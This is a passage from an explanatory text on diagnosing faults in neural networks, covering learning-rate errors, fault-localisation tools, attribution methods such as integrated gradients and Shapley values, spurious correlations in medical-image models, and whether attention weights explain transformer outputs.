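One common mistake is setting a bad learning rate, which is the number that multiplies the gradient to set the size of each training step. The braking network learned to brake under a bright sky with a learning rate of 0.025. With a learning rate of 1, the same step would raise its score for that situation from 0 to 69, past the target of 2, and the loss would jump from 4 to 4,489. The second hidden unit would become h2 = ReLU(−3·x1 − 3·x2 − 5), which is zero for every input the camera can send. Its gradient would then also be zero, so further training would never change its parameters.

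*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) presented an early tool for detecting such signs during training in Keras, a software library for building networks. After each batch of training examples, the tool records the values passed between layers, the loss, the accuracy, the weights and their latest changes. It raises an alarm if a value becomes infinite or undefined, if a layer's average is zero too often, or if an average has not changed for 50 steps. It also checks whether the loss and accuracy have stopped improving. The alarm identifies the layer and the stage of training where the problem appeared.

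The tool's designers tested it on 40 faulty programs from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. It detected a fault in 34 and correctly located it in 21. Three checks built into Keras detected 32 between them, and the best single one detected 28, but none could locate a fault. The tool's main advantage was therefore locating faults, since it detected only two more than the built-in checks combined. All 40 programs were known to be faulty, so these counts don't measure false alarms.

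In some of the other programs, the tool pointed to the wrong layer, because a bad value in one layer soon affects its neighbours. One programmer had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the tool reported an error in the second layer. The tool was also not designed to catch problems such as too little training data or the wrong number of layers.

Language models later did better at this task. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with four specialised tools on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen had a fault that the researchers' software had planted, and nine came from Stack Overflow. GPT-4 read the code, while most of the other tools also monitored training. The comparison left out DeepLocalize because its alarms do not name a specific mistake, but it included a successor, DeepDiagnosis. The main measure was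 recall, the share of the known faults that a tool found:

| Tool | Recall with one accepted fix | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A training program, like the braking network, can have several good repairs, and the second column of results takes this into account. The researchers changed settings one after another, retrained the networks and looked for versions that performed at least as well as the known fix. They found alternatives for 18 of the 22 faults, often dozens per fault. DeepFD's recall almost doubled when these counted as correct, so much of its apparent failure came from too narrow a list of accepted answers.

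GPT-4 also gave many wrong suggestions. It averaged 6.5 suggestions per program, and about six in ten of the fault types it named did not match the original fix. Its answers varied between runs even at temperature zero, and in one run it repeated the same suggestions until it reached the length limit. Its training data may have included the Stack Overflow programs, although its recall on those was only 0.62, against 1.0 on the planted faults. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better. Its suggestions are most useful as a list of changes to test by retraining.

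Tools that learn to recognise faults from examples can also be much less accurate on programs they have not seen. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, collected records of 5,542 training runs from 38 programs with planted faults and tested how well a simple classifier identified which of four types of fault each run contained. When runs of the same program appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the four types, was 0.469. When the test used only unseen programs, accuracy fell to 0.279, while guessing would score 0.25. The accuracy of the classifiers from DeepFD and a similar tool, DEFault, fell from above 0.65 to 0.32.

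The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the program instead of the fault. A classifier using the same measurements could identify which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels within each program. With six fault types, accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, because some types are more common in some programs, so recognising the program was enough for a good guess. High accuracy on familiar programs is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will work on a new one. The faults in this collection were planted, and results on naturally occurring faults could differ.

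Detecting that training has become unstable is easier than identifying the fault. In Jahan's collection, the loss exceeded one million in 219 runs, 96% of them during the first pass through the training data. A classifier using measurements from this first pass identified unstable runs well, even in programs it had not seen. An engineer can therefore catch many such faults with little computation by watching the start of training.

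### Where to look first

| Symptom | Place to look first |
|---|---|
| The answer to one prompt varies at temperature zero | Batch size and reuse of saved work on the server |
| Some users have repeated trouble and others have none | Routing and differences between servers |
| Characters from the wrong language appear in answers | The code that chooses tokens |
| The model forgets its earlier reasoning in a long session | The conversation history that the software sends |
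| The product gets worse but direct calls to the model do not | The system prompt and default settings |
| The loss explodes at the start of training | The learning rate and the scale of the input data |
| The loss hardly changes during training | The loss function, activation functions and learning rate |
| The same kind of input fails on every server and in direct calls | The model and its training data |

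## Finding which parts of the input decided the output

If the same kind of input fails on every server and in direct calls, the engineer can turn from the surrounding software to the model. The engineer can start by finding which part of the failing input led to the wrong output, which narrows down what to look for in the training data. The braking network's input has only two parts, the obstacle and the bright sky, while a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels.

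### Ablation and gradients

Ablation means removing or blanking one part of an input and running the network again. The failing input (1, 1), an obstacle under a bright sky, scores 0. Without the bright sky, the score is 2 and the car brakes. Without the obstacle, the score stays at 0. Ablation therefore attributes the failure entirely to the bright sky.

A gradient gives an estimate without removing anything. Both hidden units are on at (1, 1), so the network's three formulas combine into one:

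s = (2·x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 2·x2 + 1

The gradient is −2 for the brightness, as before, and +1 for the obstacle. Removing the sky lowers x2 by 1, so the gradient predicts that the score will rise by 2, and it does. Removing the obstacle lowers x1 by 1, so the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 1, but the score does not change.

The second prediction fails because the combined formula holds only while both units are on. If the obstacle signal fades under a bright sky, h1 reaches zero halfway:

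| Obstacle (x1) | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score falls at the predicted rate until x1 = 0.5, then rises again as h2 shrinks. A gradient is the slope at one point, so it doesn't indicate whether the score will change direction further along.

Gradients are popular because they take little computation. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, whereas ablation needs a new run for each part of the input. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient produces a saliency map, a common kind of heat map.

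### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled. For input number i of a network F:

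IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to x. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

For the braking network, take an empty road under a dull sky, (0, 0), as the baseline. On the way to (1, 1), h2 switches on at α = 0.5:

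| Part of the path | Gradient for the obstacle | Gradient for the brightness |
|---|---|---|
| α below 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| α above 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The obstacle raised the score by 1.5, and the bright sky lowered it by 1.5. These contributions add up to zero, which is the difference between the scores at (1, 1) and at the baseline. In general, the contributions computed by integrated gradients add up to this difference, a property called completeness. On a real network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

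The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an obstacle under a dull sky, only the brightness changes along the path, so the brightness gets the whole −2. If the baseline is an empty road under a bright sky, the obstacle gets 0. Both results are correct for their baselines, so an engineer needs to know the baseline to interpret the scores.

Another approach adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. The average is the Shapley value, and a widely used tool called SHAP approximates it. Adding the obstacle first raises the score by 2, and the sky then lowers it by 2. In the other order, neither changes the score. The methods therefore divide the blame for the same decision in four different ways:

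| Method, compared with (0, 0) where it needs a baseline | Obstacle | Bright sky | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (score with the part minus score without it) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the last two methods on another function and say that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective." They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets a few natural requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples, and they prove that the method is unique under other sets of requirements. All four methods in the table indicate that the bright sky worked against braking, and an engineer can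 trust that shared result more than the exact numbers.

### Tracing an error to a spurious correlation

Attribution is most useful when it points to a part of the input that should not have affected the output. Networks often learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that help predict the labels in the training data but have no real connection with the task.

*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for finding such patterns in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. It groups similar states and, for each word, shows the answer the network would give if the text ended there. In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, one of its designers compared this to stepping through a program's source code.

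In one example, a network classified an insulting comment as positive. Its running answer was negative at "ugly head" but switched to positive at "quarters" and stayed positive. A search of the training data found 28 sentences containing "quarters", 27 of them labeled positive. The designer said this imbalance was very likely the root cause.

The count is weaker evidence than it seems because about 92% of the network's 100,000 training sentences were positive. If a word with no special link to positive comments appeared in 28 sentences, an average of about 26 would be positive, and 27 or more would be positive about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the network quickly forgot the insult as it read on. Replacing "quarters" with another harmless noun would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the answer still turned positive, forgetting would be the more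 likely cause. The example ends with a plan to collect more data and retrain the network, so nobody confirmed the diagnosis.

The team also tested the tool on 28 graduate students. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that approximates a network near one input with a simple linear model. Each student had ten minutes to explain five wrong predictions:

| Average per student | DeepSeer | LIME |
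|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations, out of five | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The differences are large, but the comparison may favour DeepSeer. The researchers decided which explanations were correct by inspecting the network's internal states and training data, and DeepSeer displays those states while LIME does not. The students also did not retrain the networks to test their explanations.

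### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested a suspected spurious correlation by changing the training data. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital.

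The main measure was AUC, the probability that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals only by which hospital they came from gave 0.861.

The team then trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

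Those heat maps came from the hospital-identifying network, so they do not show that the pneumonia network used the same clues. The evidence for that comes from another experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of equal size in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
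|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on hospitals it had trained on and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores for it are imprecise, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

When retraining is too expensive, an engineer can edit a suspicious marking and see how the output changes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes comparing this change with those caused by random edits to the same kind of image. If r out of n random edits change the output more than the deliberate edit, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if none of 99 random edits changes the output as much as the deliberate one, the p-value is 0.01.

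### Checking whether a heat map depends on the network

A simple edge detector, which uses no neural network, can produce a picture similar to a heat map that outlines the main object in a photograph. Such a heat map can therefore look convincing without explaining the network's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original. If a method produces much the same map in either case, it cannot explain what the network learned.

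Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation failed. It changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values on the way back through each ReLU. In the braking network, it leaves out h2 because h2 lowers the score, and at (1, 1) it gives +2 for the obstacle and −1 for the sky. The earlier repair, which removed h2 from the decision, changes neither number.

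Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. This is partly because the method multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the parameters are, so a white digit on a black background remains visible even in the map of an untrained network.

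Later researchers questioned how much these tests show. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the tests that used specially designed tasks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that two maps can remain misleadingly similar because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still not help with a practical task.

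### Searching for faults that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether heat maps help with debugging by planting a fault in a network and checking whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the spurious correlation between animal and background. Heat maps from the methods they tested highlighted the background.

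The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The team flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from networks trained with its correct label and networks trained with its incorrect one. The maps' similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. The fault in the braking network was also a wrong label, so attribution can show an engineer that the network responded to the bright sky, but not that the label was wrong.

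The team also asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a company should sell various dog-breed classifiers. The median rating for a classifier that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some people still recommended it. Participants firmly rejected classifiers with the other faults, but mainly because they could see the predictions were wrong.

These participants could see the suspicious backgrounds in the images, but an engineer may not know what feature to look for, and the failing images may not contain it. To study this harder problem, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background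 instead.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it. But they also did so for networks that did not rely on the tag, so an engineer could have blamed it wrongly. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. In a study with 200 participants, the researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. The median ratings for dog-breed classifiers that relied on such a signal were:

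| Explanation | Uninformed group | Informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only informed users of TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers. TCAV measures how much a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the output, so the user has to suspect a concept before testing for it.

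### Erasing the evidence from images shown to current models

The networks in those studies were small by current standards. An engineer usually cannot access a commercial model's parameters or calculate its gradients, but can still edit the input. However, editing may create an image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output may then change because the image is strange, rather than because the removed part mattered.

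Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, addressed this with a matched control. They took 219 medical images, erased the lesion in each by filling it in with software, and asked a yes-or-no question such as whether the image showed a polyp. For comparison, they filled in a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer only when the lesion is erased.

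They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion, but still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images without it. The team scored each model by taking the share of erased images on which it stopped reporting the finding and subtracting the same share for the control images. A perfect model would score 1. Gemini 4 Argon did best with 0.47, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-6 Astra 0.31.

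No model reported a finding on a plain grey image, so the question alone did not produce these answers. Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion. Two specialists checked 36 of the erased images and accepted 20 as free of the finding. The models still reported it 43% of the time on those 20, and 65% of the time on the other 16. Leftover traces therefore explain part of the result but probably not all of it. The sample is small, however, and more radiologists are still reading the images.

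Training a small model on similarly edited images reduced its reports of erased lesions to 9.6%. But this kind of repair may not carry over to real images. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, one with a polyp and one without, the model did no better than before the training.

A rougher version of the same test replaces the whole image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When the researchers swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite label, four systems did not change about half of their correct answers. A medical model that received only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that received the images.

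Engineers can apply the same idea to text by changing the words that an attribution method scores highest and checking whether the answer changes when it should not. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) used this approach to find models that relied too heavily on names and topical keywords.

### What a heat map leaves open

A heat map shows which regions of the input a network's output was sensitive to, but not which features of those regions it responded to. In *Mask of Truth*, some heat maps from networks that detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays highlighted the heart, some highlighted a pacemaker, and others highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason. The pacemaker is an understandable shortcut, since pacemakers can be more common among people with enlarged hearts. But the map cannot show whether the network responds to pacemakers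 specifically or to any bright metal object. Adding a different metal object to the image would help to find out.

Some shortcuts have no specific location to highlight, such as noise from a particular scanner, which may affect the whole image. Engineers also can't count on larger networks to give clearer maps, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size.

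Attribution methods also have trouble when what matters is that something is missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested several of them on features inside a language model, using pairs of texts that differed only by a small change in sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.792 at locating sentiment the researchers had added, but only 0.520 at locating sentiment they had deleted.

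*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows how this can mislead an engineer. A network trained on images with an artificial patch often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. A Grad-CAM map of a misclassified sheep could not highlight the patch, because the patch was not in the picture. An engineer would have to look at the training images to find it.

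## What attention weights can and cannot show

As a transformer runs, it computes attention weights, which are the shares it gives to different positions in a text. These weights seem to offer a clue to what decided an output, and getting them takes less computation than ablation or gradients. An engineer with access to the model can save the weights and colour each word by its weight, but readers can easily mistake the coloured text for a record of what the model used.

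### How attention works

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer in turn updates these vectors. Attention is the step that moves information between positions.

An attention layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One position's query and another's key determine how much information moves between them, and the value determines what information moves. To compare a query with a key, the layer multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products to get a score. It divides the score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, because longer vectors would otherwise give larger scores.

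The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, the whole calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. BERT-base, an early language model from Google, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 sets of attention weights for each text.

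Suppose one head compares the current position with three tokens and gets scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that at full weight, the three values would add 0.1, 3.0 and −1.0 to the model's score for a wrong answer:

| Token | Attention weight | Effect of its value at full weight | Contribution | Total score without the token |
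|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| Second | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.04 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.74 |

The total score is 0.57, and almost all of it comes from the second token, although the first has more than three times its weight. The last column shows what happens if the engineer deletes a token and the softmax divides its share among the others. Deleting the first token, which has the most attention, makes this failure worse because the second token's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.67, which raises the score for the wrong answer.

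*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found the same mismatch in BERT. The researchers ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia excerpts and multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. A marker that separates paragraphs got very large weights but contributed little because its vectors were so short. For this marker, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. BERT also used shorter vectors for common words, while its weights hardly depended on word frequency.

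Multiplying an attention weight by the length of its vector corrects one error. But weights and lengths are never negative, so neither the weight nor the product shows whether a token pushes the output towards an answer or away from it. In the example, the third token worked against the wrong answer, but its weight of 0.1 doesn't show this. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that an explanation has to get both the size and the direction of a token's effect right, and that earlier tests of attention had checked only the size.

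### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go to some token even when none is relevant. In most language models, much of it goes to the first token, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements from a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

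The first token is a natural place for an attention sink. In a model that generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, this means that every later position can draw on the first token, which receives no information from any other token.

A token can become an attention sink regardless of its meaning. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created sinks at positions of their choice by changing which tokens a position could draw on, or by increasing the variance of a token's vector.

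An engineer who ranks the passages of a document by total attention may therefore find the opening passage at the top because it contains the sink. Leaving the first token out of the ranking helps, but deleting it from the input is a poor test, because removing the first few tokens from a model's stored context can make its output collapse whatever the question. Researchers also disagree about how much information sinks carry. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the first token carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes.

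### Following attention through the layers

Attention weights in the first layer refer to individual tokens, but in later layers they refer to positions whose vectors already contain information from other positions. Suppose a text has two positions, A and B. In the first layer, B gives 80% of its attention to A and 20% to itself. In the second, it gives 10% to A and 90% to itself. Much of what B draws from itself in the second layer came from A, so the second-layer weights alone understate A's influence.

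Attention rollout is a way to account for this mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of all heads in a layer to get a matrix W. A transformer also adds each position's previous vector to the output of the attention step, so they give half the weight to that vector:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own information. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each input token's estimated share in the final vector. In the two-position example, B's first-layer shares become 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and its second-layer shares become 0.05 and 0.95. The rollout share of A is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, compared with an attention weight of 10% in the last layer.

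Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb should agree with "key". They blanked each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by attention. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout |
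|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

By the last layer, rollout was a much better guide than raw attention. It helped far less on a larger model that classifies sentiment, where the last layer's correlation with gradients rose only from 0.09 with raw attention to 0.13 with rollout.

Rollout treats all heads as equally important and ignores the size and direction of the values. In the three-token example, it would still rank the first token highest. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same result whichever output the engineer wants to explain.

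In models that generate text, rollout favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this and recommended a correction. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout performed poorly on a generative model. On a question-answering dataset, it scored 23.1 for mean average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the relevant parts first. The paper's own method, which changes attention and records the effect on the output, scored 73.7.

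### Weighting attention by gradients

An engineer can account for the values by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the three-token example, the gradients are 0.1, 3.0 and −1.0, so the products are 0.07, 0.6 and −0.1, which exactly match the contributions in the table. In a full model, later layers can make the output depend nonlinearly on a weight, so the product is only an estimate of the token's contribution.

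*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that, in earlier tests on text classifiers, attention multiplied by its gradient ranked the importance of words better than attention alone. Long answers are harder to explain because a language model computes new attention weights for every token it writes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that an engineer needs a separate attribution for each one.

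Gradients can also help find the attention heads that matter for a task. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) used them to study translation models on 50 linguistic phenomena. The results correlated with those from changing heads directly, and the gradient method took over 96% less computation.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

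By the late 2010s, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice, mostly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then applied a single attention layer. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

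Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On movie reviews, their rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, and their correlation with the effect of deletion was about 0.3. When the researchers replaced the recurrent part with a simple network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had mixed information from the whole review into each word's vector, so the weight on a word no longer reflected that word alone.

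For the second test, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. They often found such weights. In one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste", while an alternative pattern highlighted "was", and the network's score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random also made little difference in many cases. Detecting diabetes in medical records was one exception, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

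The three-token example shows why such alternatives exist. Its weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.57, but so do weights of 0, 0.3925 and 0.6075. With the second set, the token that gets the most attention works against the answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters that are trained together with its other layers and must work for every input, so the weights can't be set freely for each text. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false.

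They then checked whether attention mattered for these tasks. A network that sorted news articles scored 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned attention. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. A task that hardly needs attention can't show whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the two news datasets.

Next, they trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using different attention. This worked on several datasets, although the patterns were usually less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they passed each set to a simpler network that looks at every word without its context:

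| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than equal weights on all four tasks, so they contained information about which words were useful. On three of the tasks, the alternative weights were much worse. But the network trained to differ had itself scored 0.905 on movie reviews, as high as the original, so it could make good predictions with attention weights that were a poor guide to the important words.

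An engineer can treat learned attention as evidence about which words tend to be useful for a task, but it is much weaker evidence about why the network gave one particular answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar distinction between a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, and a faithful one, which matches how the network reached its output. They said that alternative attention patterns should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious.

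Both sides experimented on networks with one attention layer, but modern language models have many. Researchers now generally accept the caution for transformers too. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) says that a high weight need not mean causal importance, and that weights don't capture information that travels indirectly through other heads and layers.

Comparing failed and successful runs can be just as uninformative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way.

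### Learning which heads to trust

Some attention heads are much more informative than others, but averaging treats them all equally. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. The model answered 21 yards, listing his three kicks as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head concentrated on those three distances in the report. Two others highlighted words with no obvious connection to the answer, and the average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

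Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns a coefficient for each head. For a source s, such as a word or a passage, the attribution score is:

score(s) = Σ θ_h × a_h(s)

Here a_h(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is the head's coefficient. The sum runs over every head in every layer. Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its attention to passage A and 0.1 to passage B, and another gives 0.1 to A and 0.6 to B. The plain average ranks A first, with 0.45 against 0.35. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 0.1 for the first head and 0.9 for the second, the weighted sum ranks B first, with 0.55 against 0.17.

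AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. For each training example, it hides about half of the input tokens, chosen at random, and measures the probability of the original answer. It does this 32 times with different tokens. It then fits the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens predicts the answer's probability as closely as possible. Training on 2,000 examples takes about 64,000 runs of the model.

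Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included summarising news, answering questions from documents, and tracing a final answer back to the model's written reasoning. They measured how far the probability of an answer fell after they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations.

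AT2 beat both average attention and gradients. Average attention did especially badly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 performed about as well as a method that runs many new ablations for every answer (32 to 256 in the tests). Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so an engineer may not need to retrain them for each new kind of document.

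Once trained, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of a single run of the model, while repeated ablation needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. Training takes 64,000 runs, so AT2 saves computation overall only after about 2,000 answers. It therefore suits a team that checks thousands of answers, while an engineer with one wrong answer to explain is better off running the ablations, unless somebody has already trained coefficients for that model.

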